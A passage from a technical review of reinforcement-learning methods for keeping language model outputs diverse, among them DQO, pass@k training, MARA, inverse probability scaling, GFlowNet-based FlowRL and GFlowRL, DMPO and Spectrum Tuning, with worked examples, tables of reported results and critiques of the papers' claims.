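usually with a KL penalty as well. To give each response its own training signal, DQO measures how much the group would lose without it:

r(x, y_i) + α log( det(L + I) / det(L₋ᵢ + I) ),

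where L₋ᵢ is the matrix without response i, and I shrinks to match. The denominator doesn't depend on response i, so dividing by it only reduces noise.

Suppose two of the four programming jokes from the previous section, the "bug" jokes, have identical embeddings, while the other two are unrelated to them and to each other. At α = 1, each "bug" joke gets a diversity reward of 0.41, and each of the others gets 0.69. DQO divides quality rewards by a typical maximum, so this gap of 0.29 is more than a quarter of the top quality reward.

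The paper also derives an optimal distribution over whole groups of responses. When α equals the KL coefficient β, and without the added identity matrix, a group's probability is proportional to the squared volume spanned by rescaled vectors, one for each response. The direction of each vector depends on the response's meaning, and its length depends on the response's reward and reference probability. This helps illustrate the trade-off, but a language model samples each response independently, so it cannot coordinate a group in this way. It can learn to mix answers evenly, but some groups will still contain repeats.

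### DQO's results

The experiments used two small models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for GSM8K and Llama-3.2-1B for news summaries, short stories and Dolly (a set of general instructions). A reward model scored quality in every task, and each group had four responses. The quality columns below show reward-model scores for Dolly and the percentage of problems solved for GSM8K.

| Task and training | Distinct-4 | One response | Best of ten |
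|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly, PPO | 0.64 | 5.65 | 8.39 |
| Dolly, unlikeliness reward | 0.70 | 5.86 | 8.50 |
| Dolly, entropy bonus | 0.75 | 4.71 | 7.70 |
| Dolly, DQO | 0.69 | 5.92 | 8.74 |
| GSM8K, GRPO | 0.32 | 76.8 | 87.9 |
| GSM8K, entropy bonus | 0.38 | 77.0 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K, DQO | 0.42 | 76.3 | 91.2 |

DQO improved on ordinary training in both tasks. Of the simpler methods, the unlikeliness reward nearly matched it on Dolly, and the entropy bonus solved slightly more GSM8K problems. DQO's advantage was doing reasonably well on both tasks, whereas the unlikeliness reward did worse on GSM8K and the entropy bonus lowered quality on Dolly. For summaries and for stories of three or four sentences, the paper's plots show DQO ahead of PPO on all six diversity measures, with similar or better quality.

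Most of these measures are based on wording. In a small human study, participants compared DQO with the baseline on 18 prompts and gave DQO an average diversity preference of 0.66, where 0.5 is a tie. The paper describes these ratings as highly correlated with GPT-4o-mini's, but the correlation between the published scores is only about 0.4.

The weight γ on the identity matrix strongly affects how much the diversity score penalizes duplicates. With two responses, the determinant is (1 + γ)² − s², so a duplicate pair scores lower than an unrelated pair by the amount in the second column.

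| γ | Cost of a duplicate | Dolly distinct-4 | Dolly quality | GSM8K distinct-4 | GSM8K solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 0.29 | 0.69 | 6.56 | 0.42 | 76.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 6.72 | 0.49 | 77.5% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.96 | 3.44 | 0.79 | 73.3% |

A weight of 0.5 beat the default on both diversity and quality in both tasks, so the main results may understate what DQO can do. However, the paper gives the default's quality on Dolly as 6.56 in this comparison of weights and 5.92 in the main comparison. That discrepancy is larger than DQO's lead over PPO, which makes the claim of better quality doubtful.

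Diversity also depends on group size. With two responses per group, distinct-4 on Dolly was 0.62, slightly below PPO's, while groups of eight reached 0.79. Computing the determinant takes almost no time. A training step on the reasoning task took about 36 seconds with DQO and 37 with GRPO.

### Rewarding the best of k attempts

A set score can also reward only the best response, with no term for diversity. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gives a group of k answers a score of 1 if any of them is correct and 0 otherwise.

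Scoring a set by its best response encourages varied attempts only when the model cannot predict which approach will work. Suppose method A solves 90% of puzzles of some kind, only method B solves the rest, and the model cannot distinguish the two groups. With one attempt, the best policy always uses A. With two, it uses A 90% of the time on each attempt, and with eight, only 58%. At least one of the eight attempts then succeeds on 99.8% of puzzles, compared with 90% for a policy that always uses A, but a single attempt succeeds only 56% of the time.

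If methods A and B both always work, a policy that no longer uses B is just as good as one that uses both. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) notes that best-of-k training with a single known reward always has an optimal policy that gives only one response.

The gradient leads to the same conclusion. For a prompt that the model answers correctly with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, and its gradient is

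k (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇q.

On any one prompt, this points in the same direction as ordinary training for accuracy and differs only in weight. At k = 8, the weight is 3.8 when q is 0.1 and 0.06 when q is 0.5. In the puzzle example, B survives because the model still fails the puzzles that need B, so those puzzles get more weight.

Chen and colleagues sample 32 responses and average the signal over every possible group of k, which avoids the noise of drawing groups at random. The resulting advantages depend only on how many of the 32 are correct, so a rare correct solution gets the same advantage as a common one. With k = 8, the total signal is strongest when 25% of responses are correct, compared with 50% in ordinary training. It disappears when fewer than eight responses are wrong, because every group then contains a correct answer.

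The table gives results on Enigmata, a collection of logic puzzles, for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct.

| Training | 7B, pass@1 | 7B, pass@k | 32B, pass@1 | 32B, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 10.1% | 10.9% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary | 12.9% | 21.3% | 45.2% | 56.0% |
| Pass@k | 17.9% | 29.8% | 44.5% | 57.4% |
| Pass@k, then ordinary | 30.8% | 40.6% | 46.8% | 57.9% |

The smaller model improved a lot, but much of its final gain came from one category, Crypto, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%. The 32-billion-parameter model improved only slightly.

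On mazes, pass@k training made the model's wrong answers more varied, while ordinary training did not. Chen and colleagues also found that the fading signal on easy problems was important, because the training reward stopped improving when they kept the full signal there. These results support using pass@k training to solve harder problems, but they provide little evidence about whether it keeps several good answers to a prompt the model already handles well.

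### Polychromic objectives

Hamid and colleagues put diversity back into the set score. Their polychromic objective for a set of n responses is

f = (mean reward) × d,

where d is the share of distinct responses, or 0 if all are the same. Every response in a set receives the same advantage. Orney, Hamid and colleagues (2026), in *Poly-EPO*, adapt this to language models. They sample N responses, form many overlapping sets of n, and subtract the average set score from each set's score. A response's advantage is then the average over the sets that contain it, which can replace the usual advantage in GRPO. A language model judge decides which responses use the same strategy.

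Unlike Darling, this method can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose n = 2 and there are four samples: three correct solutions that use the same approach and one wrong solution that uses a different approach. A pair of correct solutions scores 0 because they are alike, while a mixed pair scores 0.5.

| Response | Polychromic advantage | Darling advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct solution | −0.08 | +0.08 |
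| The wrong solution | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Orney and colleagues intend this, because an unfamiliar method may fail several times before the model learns to use it. But some methods never work, and the score can still favor trying them. If a problem has one correct class of answer and one wrong class, the polychromic score for sets of four is highest when the model is wrong 37% of the time. Dividing credit differently within the set would not change this, because it follows from the objective itself.

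Hamid and colleagues tested the objective mostly on small networks that move through grid worlds, with sets of four drawn from eight attempts. In a task that required finding and picking up an object, it achieved a success rate of 63.2%, against 33.4% for PPO and 39.8% for REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm. In others, its advantage over the better baseline was only two or three points. On a task of listing triangles in a memorized graph, the polychromic version found a greater number of distinct triangles than PPO but made slightly more invalid ones, which fits the calculation above. For language models, Orney and colleagues report gains of up to 20% in pass@k on mathematics.

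### Set scores for open-ended writing

Most of this research is on mathematics, but a few 2026 papers score sets of open-ended responses. One is on Team-GRPO, which credits each response with its effect on the whole group's reward. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) trains models for role-play with a group-level score for semantic diversity, and replaces the usual reward-model score with comparisons between pairs of responses. It reports 30% more clusters of responses on average.

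GX-Chen and colleagues propose a set score that needs no measure of diversity. Their method, Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA), replaces the single reward with many possible rewards, which could represent readers with different tastes. For each reward, it takes the score of the best response in the set, then averages these scores. A response that no reader wants therefore adds nothing to the score, however unusual it is. Suppose a request for a story is equally likely to come from someone who wants a sad, a funny or a frightening one, and each reader would accept only one particular story. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for any set of two or more responses, the only optimal policy produces each of the three stories a third of the time.

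ROSA thus creates the uncertainty that best-of-k training needs, but a developer must supply a realistic range of rewards. If that range omits a taste, training does not reward the model for keeping the stories that would satisfy it. GX-Chen and colleagues ran their large-scale experiments on reasoning, so it is still unknown whether anyone can build such a range for creative writing.

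## Training towards a target in which all good answers are likely

ROSA scores sets of stories in a way that indirectly makes an even split between good stories optimal. A developer can also choose a target distribution in which every good answer is likely, then look for a reward or loss whose optimum is that distribution. Preference matching does this with a target of exp(r). The methods below build their targets from rewards, and some also use the reference model. Data on how often people give each answer can also supply a target, but that is a different problem.

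### MARA

GX-Chen and colleagues follow their analysis of KL-regularized training with a method called Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). It keeps the usual objective and changes only the rewards. At the optimum of that objective, two responses are equally likely when

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β log( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ).

MARA adjusts the rewards so that this holds for every pair of good responses.

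1. Sample a batch of responses and score them.
2. Count a response as good if its reward is at least a threshold τ.
3. Find the good response with the highest reference probability and call it the anchor, z.
4. Give every good response y the new reward r(z) + β log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) ), and leave the other rewards alone.
5. Train on the new rewards as usual.

Substituting the new reward into the optimum gives every good response the same weight, π_ref(z) exp( r(z) / β ), where z is the anchor response. In the three-answer example at β = 0.1, A is the anchor, and B receives an extra β log 2 in reward, which makes its weight equal to A's.

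| Threshold τ | Rewards of A, B and C | Optimal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| No MARA | 1, 1, 0.9 | 0.640, 0.320, 0.039 |
| 0.95 | 1, 1.069, 0.9 | 0.485, 0.485, 0.030 |
| 0.9 | 1, 1.069, 1.179 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 |

The threshold τ therefore matters greatly for an answer like C. When the range of rewards is known in advance, τ can be a constant. Otherwise, GX-Chen and colleagues suggest setting it to an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch.

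The even split is optimal at any β, but training pushes towards it only weakly when β is small. Once the KL penalty is subtracted, the training signal for a good response is a constant minus β log π(y), so MARA acts like an entropy bonus that applies only to good responses. If the policy gives A 99% of the time and B 1%, B's signal exceeds A's by 0.46 at β = 0.1, but by only 0.005 at β = 0.001.

For free text, the target gives equal probability to each distinct wording of a good response rather than to each good idea. If a thousand acceptable responses recommend boxing and ten recommend judo, boxing gets 99% of the probability. Long responses also tend to receive larger bonuses because, as in DivPO, extra length lowers their probability.

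The derivation covers only reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues also use MARA with forward KL, and in one of their simulations both versions spread probability evenly over the good answers. However, the forward KL formula gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.49 and 0.04 in the example, and the error grows as the reference model favors one answer more strongly. If the reference model made A 999 times as likely as B, and there were no other answers, the bonus would overcorrect and raise B's probability to about 86%.

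### MARA's experiments

Besides the task of choosing 1 or 2, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 WildChat prompts, sampling five responses per prompt and scoring their quality with a reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives results on NoveltyBench's curated prompts, with quality scores from a second reward model.

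| Training | Quality | Embedding diversity | distinct₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

Each distinct₁₀ score has a standard error of about 0.25, so only the forward KL version shows a reasonably clear gain over RLOO. The reverse KL version, which the theory fits exactly, had the lowest embedding diversity. Ordinary training had hardly reduced the number of distinct answers in this experiment, so there was little collapse to correct. The small groups may also have limited MARA, since the only good response in a group is its own anchor and gets no bonus.

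The other test used a chemical language model, which writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, resemblance to known drugs, and whether a program could find a way to synthesize the molecule. In the harder ALL-AMIDE task, every step of the synthesis also had to be an amide coupling, a common type of reaction. The baseline was REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning algorithm for molecules. The table shows how many different molecules each method found above a reward cut-off in 10,000 reward evaluations, averaged over five runs. The last two columns use the best of three values of sigma, a REINVENT setting that balances the reward against the pretrained model.

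| Task and cut-off | REINVENT | MARA | REINVENT, best sigma | MARA, best sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 0.80 | 6,569 | 6,834 | 6,746 | 6,834 |
| SYNTH, 0.85 | 1,614 | 1,796 | 1,614 | 1,796 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.80 | 5,433 | 5,635 | 5,544 | 5,635 |
| ALL-AMIDE, 0.85 | 1,098 | 1,235 | 1,488 | 1,404 |

At the default sigma, MARA found 4% to 12% more molecules than REINVENT. When each method used its best sigma, the gain shrank to under 2% at the lower cut-off, and REINVENT found more in the last row. The two methods scored about the same on measures of structural diversity. MARA takes little compute and seems to do no harm here, but there is fairly little evidence that it helps on realistic tasks.

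### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, place the fault in expected reward itself. They consider a policy with one adjustable number z_i per answer and probabilities p_i proportional to exp(z_i). Gradient ascent on expected reward changes z_i at the rate

p_i ( r_i − r̄ ),

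where r̄ is the policy's average reward. A and B have equal rewards, but A's number initially rises twice as fast because the policy samples A twice as often. Following these equations through the three-answer example, the ratio of A to B grows from 2:1 to about 4:1 by the time C has fallen to 1%, and to 10:1 by the time C has fallen to 0.1%.

Sinha and colleagues overstate the problem when they call collapse inevitable under this objective and argue that KL penalties only soften it. If all the answers have equal rewards, r_i − r̄ is zero, and so is the expected update. A KL penalty also changes the objective to one whose optimum keeps B.

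Their remedy, inverse probability scaling (IPS), replaces each reward r_i with r_i / p_i and treats p_i as a constant when computing the gradient. The expected change in z_i becomes

Σ_k p_k ( r_k / p_k ) ( 1[i = k] − p_i ) = r_i − p_i Σ_k r_k,

where 1[i = k] is 1 if i and k are the same answer and 0 otherwise. This is zero when p_i = r_i / Σ_k r_k, so each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. In the example, the rewards add up to 2.9, which gives A and B 0.345 each and C 0.310. Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to this distribution if no reward is negative. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.1 barely changes the split, to 0.354, 0.345 and 0.301.

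The same update is the gradient of Σ_k r_k log p_k, so IPS amounts to fitting a target proportional to the reward by minimizing forward KL. As with forward KL in f-DPG, the practical difficulty is that rarely sampled answers get very large weights.

The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability as its share of the group, p̂, and divides the reward by max(p̂, ε) to cap the weight. In the earlier group of A, A, B and C, the rewards become 2, 2, 4 and 3.6. The advantages are −0.99 for each A, 1.21 for B and 0.77 for C. Ordinary GRPO gives A and B the same positive advantage and C a negative one.

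IPS works only if outcomes can repeat. In a group of eight stories with different wording, every p̂ is 1/8, so GRPO's normalization cancels the division by p̂. To use IPS for open-ended writing, a developer would need a classifier that groups responses by meaning, like the one Darling uses.

Sinha and colleagues tested IPS on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have many valid solutions, all of them known. The model, Gemma-3 4B Instruct, had to propose causal graphs that fit given observations, block structures that match a view from above, or logical formulas that match a set of inputs and outputs. A valid answer earned 1 and any other answer 0. The table gives the share of valid solutions that each model found.

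| Training | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but the tasks suit the method very well because they have short answers, exact checks and a known list of outcomes. The figure for causal graphs is the best of 15 combinations of group size and ε. The others ranged from 17.6%, with groups of four, to 42.2%. The results are more erratic than the clear trade-off Sinha and colleagues describe between accurate probability estimates and stable training. At ε = 0.2, groups of 16, 32 and 64 gave 43.9%, 25.6% and 42.2%.

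IPS-GRPO was also tested on molecules, with a different protein from the MARA experiments. On SYNTH, it found 7,371 molecules above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, and 1,580 above 0.85, compared with 418. On ALL-AMIDE, with 5,000 evaluations, it found 1,478 molecules above 0.80, and REINVENT found one. The comparison didn't include ordinary GRPO, so some of the gain may come from switching to GRPO. If most sampled molecules were unique, the scaling itself would have had little effect.

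### When poor answers outnumber good ones

A policy that samples in proportion to reward can give mostly poor answers if there are many of them and each gets some reward. Suppose a prompt has 10 good answers with a reward of 1 and 10,000 poor ones with a reward of 0.1. The good answers' rewards add up to 10 and the poor ones' to 1,000, so the policy gives a good answer only about 1% of the time. HypoSpace avoids this problem because invalid answers get a reward of exactly 0, but reward models rarely score bad answers at exactly 0.

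Darling is less affected by this. With two classes of answer, it reaches the same equilibrium as IPS. But with ten equally good classes and an eleventh of quality 0.5, Darling gives the eleventh class no probability, while IPS gives it 4.8%.

Exponentiating the rewards shifts probability towards good answers. If the target is proportional to exp(r/β) with β = 0.1, each good answer is e⁹, or about 8,100, times as likely as each poor one, and the good answers together get 89% of the probability. This is not enough for long text, because nonsense responses vastly outnumber good ones, the same problem that made the output of plain preference matching unreadable. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, responses of 100 tokens and a reward gap of 0.9, β would have to be below about 0.0008 for good answers to outweigh the nonsense, and at that setting C in the three-answer example would get almost no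 probability.

Multiplying by the reference probability works better, because the total probability of poor responses under the reference then matters, not their number. If that total is 90%, the target π_ref exp(r/β) still gives good answers 99.9% of the probability at β = 0.1. However, A and B return to their 2:1 ratio. MARA avoids this by using the reference probabilities below the threshold and equal weights above it, but any nonsense that the reward model scores above the threshold then gets the same weight as a good answer.

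### GFlowNets and FlowRL

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are models trained to build objects step by step and produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. They are named by analogy with flowing water. A total flow Z enters at the start and divides at each step according to the policy, and the amount that reaches each finished object should equal its reward. In text generation, only one sequence of tokens leads to each response y to a prompt x, so the condition is Z(x) π(y | x) = reward.

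Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, apply this to language models, with π_ref exp(r/β) in the role of the reward. Taking logarithms and squaring the mismatch gives a loss called trajectory balance:

L = ( log Z_φ(x) + log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y) / β )².

Nobody can compute Z exactly, because it is a sum over all possible responses. FlowRL therefore trains a small three-layer network, Z_φ, to predict log Z from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. The paper's β is the inverse of the β used here, so its setting of 15 corresponds to β ≈ 0.067. Before computing the loss, FlowRL rescales rewards within each group, as GRPO does.

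If this loss is zero for every response, the policy is π_ref exp(r/β) / Z, the ordinary KL-regularized optimum from the start of the report. FlowRL can therefore keep B half as likely as A, but its loss does not push them towards equal probability. GRPO without a KL penalty is not guaranteed to preserve this ratio.

In practice, FlowRL divides the two log-probabilities by the response's length, because summing them over thousands of tokens made training unstable. For responses of the same length, this changes the target in the same way as dividing β by that length, so a reward gap between 1,000-token responses counts 1,000 times as much. With rewards of 0 and 1, this only removes wrong answers more completely, but with graded rewards it would also remove answers that are nearly as good as the best.

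Zhu and colleagues used FlowRL to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics. They report average gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO, with more varied solutions. In later tests on HypoSpace, however, FlowRL found fewer solutions than GRPO on two of the three tasks.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that the learned network that estimates Z contributes almost nothing. Average accuracy was 36.19% when they replaced its output with random numbers and 35.61% with the real network. This is because Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so its contribution to the gradient averages to roughly zero over the policy's own samples, whatever its value. A poor estimate only adds noise, and in FlowRL the noise was large. In one run of 421 steps, the size of the gradient exceeded a million at 55 steps, whereas its average in GRPO was 0.24.

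GFlowRL removes the network and estimates log Z from the group, as the average of

r(x, y) / β + log π_ref(y | x) − log π(y | x).

All these values would be equal at the optimum. At the first step, when the policy still equals the reference, this amounts to subtracting the group's average reward, much as GRPO does. Liu and colleagues report stable training on models of up to 235 billion parameters. They also report that a 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2,048 on the programming site Codeforces, 144 points above FlowRL. These results are evidence of better training but not of greater diversity. Among equally good answers, the target still gives higher probability to those that were more likely under the reference model.

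### Matching a target within the group

Distribution-matching policy optimization (DMPO), which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, introduced, drops the reference model from the target and avoids Z by considering only the sampled responses. For a group of G responses, it computes a target share

p_i = exp( r_i / α ) / Σ_j exp( r_j / α )

and the policy's own share

q_i = exp( ℓ_i ) / Σ_j exp( ℓ_j ),

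where ℓ_i is the average log-probability per token of response i. The loss is the usual GRPO loss plus

λ (1/G) Σ_i ( p_i − q_i )².

The squared error stands in for forward KL, whose gradient can become very large when some q_i is close to zero.

For the group A, A, B and C with α = 0.1 and one-token answers, the target shares are 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.11, and the policy's shares are 0.38, 0.38, 0.19 and 0.06. The extra term therefore moves probability from A to B and C, and A and B are equally likely when the term is minimized.

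Averaging log-probability over tokens makes the target much sharper than it looks for long responses. Li, Li and colleagues used α = 1/15, so a reward gap of 0.1 requires a gap of 1.5 in log-probability per token. If two responses are each 400 tokens long, the better one must be e⁶⁰⁰ times as likely as the other. Their claim that the policy ends up sampling in proportion to exp(r/α) therefore does not hold for text of this length. The sharper target may also explain why DMPO had lower entropy than GRPO during training, which they interpret as structured diversity.

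They tested DMPO mainly on optimization puzzles such as finding a short route through a set of cities, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. The quality ratio compares a solution's value with that of a conventional solver's solution, and is zero if the solution is invalid. The first two columns are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on puzzles with images, and the last is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics tests.

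| Training | Valid solutions | Quality ratio | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% | 42.5% |
| FlowRL | 58.6% | 38.9% | 40.2% |
| DMPO, matching term only | 57.1% | 38.5% | – |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% | 44.5% |

The matching term alone did about as well as GRPO, and combining the two produced the gain. DMPO took 125 seconds per training step, compared with 109 for GRPO. The main text recommends an α between 0.8 and 1.2 and a λ between 0.3 and 0.7, but the appendix uses α = 1/15 and λ = 2, so the appendix values are a better starting point for replication. At λ = 2, the quality ratio stayed between 42% and 43% as α decreased from 1/5 to 1/15, then fell to 38.2% at 1/20.

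The evidence for diversity is indirect. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the quality ratio reached 58.3% for DMPO and 51.9% for GRPO, which would be consistent with DMPO's attempts differing more. However, DMPO's ratio for a single attempt was 25.9% in that analysis, far below the 43.1% in the main results, so it is hard to tell how much the extra attempts added. A direct count of different solutions would be more convincing. Like DivPO, DMPO cannot restore an answer that is missing from the sampled responses.

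### What each method needs

The table shows each target applied to the three-answer example, with β or α set to 0.1 and no division by length. The DMPO row covers only its matching term.

| Method | A | B | C | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA, τ = 0.95 | 0.485 | 0.485 | 0.030 | A threshold and reference probabilities |
| IPS | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.310 | Outcomes that repeat, to estimate their frequencies |
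| FlowRL | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.039 | Reference probabilities and an extra network |
| GFlowRL | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.039 | Reference probabilities |
| DMPO | 0.422 | 0.422 | 0.155 | A temperature and a weight for the matching term |

IPS is the most natural choice when answers are short and a program can check them, since its requirements are then easy to meet and its measured gains are the largest. MARA suits tasks where a developer can say what counts as good enough but the reference model strongly favours one answer. For stories or advice, where the same idea can take many forms, the obvious way to extend IPS is to count semantic classes instead of strings. The other targets treat every wording as a separate answer, so a policy could match them closely and still repeat one idea.

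## Matching a known distribution of answers

A developer sometimes knows the right proportions in advance, without deriving them from rewards. A model simulating a fair die should produce each number equally often, and one simulating a survey should give each answer as often as the respondents did. Stating the proportions in the prompt does not reliably make the model match them. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test in which two answers should have appeared 70% and 30% of the time. The model favoured one answer by about 670 to 1 before the prompt gave these proportions, and by about 2.5 million to 1 afterwards.

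### A loss for proportions

If p(y | x) is the target probability of answer y, the usual training loss is the cross-entropy

L = −Σ_y p(y | x) log π(y | x) = KL(p ‖ π) + H(p).

The entropy of the target, H(p), does not depend on the policy, so minimizing L is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖π). The loss is lowest when π equals p and higher when the policy is too varied or too narrow.

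Suppose 55% of survey respondents chose option A, 20% chose B, 15% chose C and 10% chose D. The table compares these proportions with those of a model that nearly always answers A and a model that ignores the survey proportions.

| | Respondents | Narrow model | Even model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 99% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 0.33% | 25% |
| C | 15% | 0.33% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 0.33% | 25% |
| Entropy | 1.17 | 0.07 | 1.39 |
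| KL(p ‖ π) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.22 |
| Chance of matching a random respondent | 37.5% | 54.6% | 25% |

A reward for entropy would favour the even model over the respondents' own distribution. Training with cross-entropy instead moves both models toward that distribution, making the narrow model more varied and the even model less varied. Each gradient step changes an option's logit in proportion to p − π, which for A is −0.44 in the narrow model and +0.30 in the even one.

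The last row shows why a reward for guessing a respondent's answer would not make a policy match the distribution. The best policy under that reward always answers A and is right 55% of the time, while a policy that matches the respondents' distribution exactly is right only 37.5% of the time.

The choice of test metric also affects how the models compare. Survey researchers often use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. If A to D are steps on a scale, the distance is 0.78 for the narrow model and 0.70 for the even one. These distances are almost the same, although the models' KL divergences differ by a factor of six.

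The model can also be trained on individual answers instead of a list of probabilities. If 100 answers consist of 55 A, 20 B, 15 C and 10 D, the average of −log π(y) over them is the same loss.

### Dice, names and biographies

*Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) applied this loss to three instruct models. Before this training, Gemma-7B and Llama-2-13B chose the number 5 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number from 1 to 10. None of the three models produced all ten numbers in 1,000 attempts.

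The target for this task was uniform. Listing every valid English first name is hard, so the researchers used a sample of 200 names from US birth records as the target. Each answer also needs an end marker. Without one, "1" would count as the beginning of "10", and the model could never make the two equally likely.

Training took at most 50 steps and changed less than 0.1% of the parameters.

| Model | Number entropy, before | Number entropy, after | Different names in 1,000, before | Different names in 1,000, after |
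|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 1.16 | 2.28 | 170 | 442 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.07 | 2.29 | 129 | 490 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.88 | 2.30 | 225 | 479 |

The number results show a very close fit, because 2.30 is the highest possible entropy for ten numbers and only a uniform distribution reaches it. The name results are weaker evidence because they show that the models used more names (a comparable sample of births contained 714), but not that each name appeared about as often as among real babies.

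Most of the names the models produced were not among the 200 in the training sample. This is desirable, since a perfect fit would have limited the models to those 200. When the target came from a sample, the researchers stopped training before the loss reached its minimum.

They also trained the models on five kinds of random choice and tested them on a sixth. Entropy rose on the unfamiliar task for all three models. For example, Llama-2's entropy for fruits rose from 2.33 to 3.28, even though it hadn't been trained on fruits.

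After training on all six kinds, Llama-2 wrote 1,000 fictional biographies, a task it had not practised. The number of people called Evelyn fell from 284 to 11, and the number born in 1985 fell from 764 to 211. However, the number of women fell only from 966 to 762. The model had learned to vary its answers more, but its training had not specified a gender balance. A separate model trained on 210 sets of attributes with a roughly even gender balance produced 487 women and 478 men.

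Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more widely in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They trained 12 models to draw numbers from 24 families of mathematical distributions, then tested them on 12 other families.

One version of the method calculates the correct probability for every next token. For a 20-sided die, a model that writes one digit at a time should start with "1" 55% of the time, because 11 of the 20 numbers start with that digit. It should start with "2" 10% of the time and with each digit from "3" to "9" 5% of the time. A bonus for token entropy would push these probabilities towards equality, so the 20 numbers would no longer be equally likely.

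The other version trains on sampled numbers. It used about ten times as many updates, but the two versions performed equally well with the same number of updates. Both typically cut the distance from the target to between a quarter and a half of its original value.

### Spectrum Tuning

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) extends training on sampled outcomes to human opinions and text. Its dataset has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources and includes survey answers, film ratings, haikus, baby names and draws from random distributions. Many sequences contain one person's answers, so that the model can learn to adapt to an individual.

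Each training sequence starts with a description of the task, followed by many outputs in random order, some with their own inputs. With z as the description, x_j as an input and y_j as an output, the loss is

L = −Σ_j log π( y_j | z, x₁, y₁, …, x_{j−1}, y_{j−1}, x_j ).

The loss covers only the outputs. To predict the first output, the model has just the description and any input, so it minimizes the loss by matching the distribution of the task's outputs. For later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier examples, an ability Sorensen and colleagues call in-context steerability. They omit the description 20% of the time, and in those cases they exclude the first output from the loss. They train for a single pass through the data because repeated passes could lead the model to memorize particular samples instead of learning the distribution.

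The table gives averages over three models, trained from the base versions of Gemma-3-12B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. The first three rows show the number of different valid answers in 100 attempts, on 22 tasks where a program can check validity.

| | Base | Instruct | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Valid answers, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
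| Valid answers, both | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence from target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| IFEval | 49% | 82% | 50% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 14.7% | 47.2% | 13.3% |

Spectrum Tuning increased coverage most when the prompt contained only a description. Base models often gave invalid answers there, while instruct models repeated themselves. When the prompt included examples, the base models already did well, and Spectrum Tuning added only about five answers.

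On steerability, the trained models had a lower loss than the base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons, but accuracy improved in only three and worsened in two. The World Values Survey shows how loss and accuracy can differ. The instruct version of Gemma predicted a person's next answer correctly 40.4% of the time, nearly as often as the Spectrum-Tuned version (42.6%). But the instruct version was far too confident in its first choice, and typically gave the person's actual answer a probability of only about 2%, compared with 26% after Spectrum Tuning.

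Spectrum-Tuned models fit the target distributions better than the base models in 10 of 21 comparisons, about equally well in 10 and worse in one. These results slightly understate the benefit, because the test ignores probability assigned to invalid answers. Base models assigned only about half of their probability to valid answers, while Spectrum-Tuned models assigned over 90%.

The ablations suggest that the choice of data matters more for this fit than the long sequences do. Training only on the first output of each sequence gave a divergence of 0.067, as good as the full method. Replacing the data with questions that have one correct answer gave 0.111, compared with 0.086 for an equally small sample of the original data. The long sequences mainly helped when the prompt contained examples.

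### Surveys and disagreement among raters

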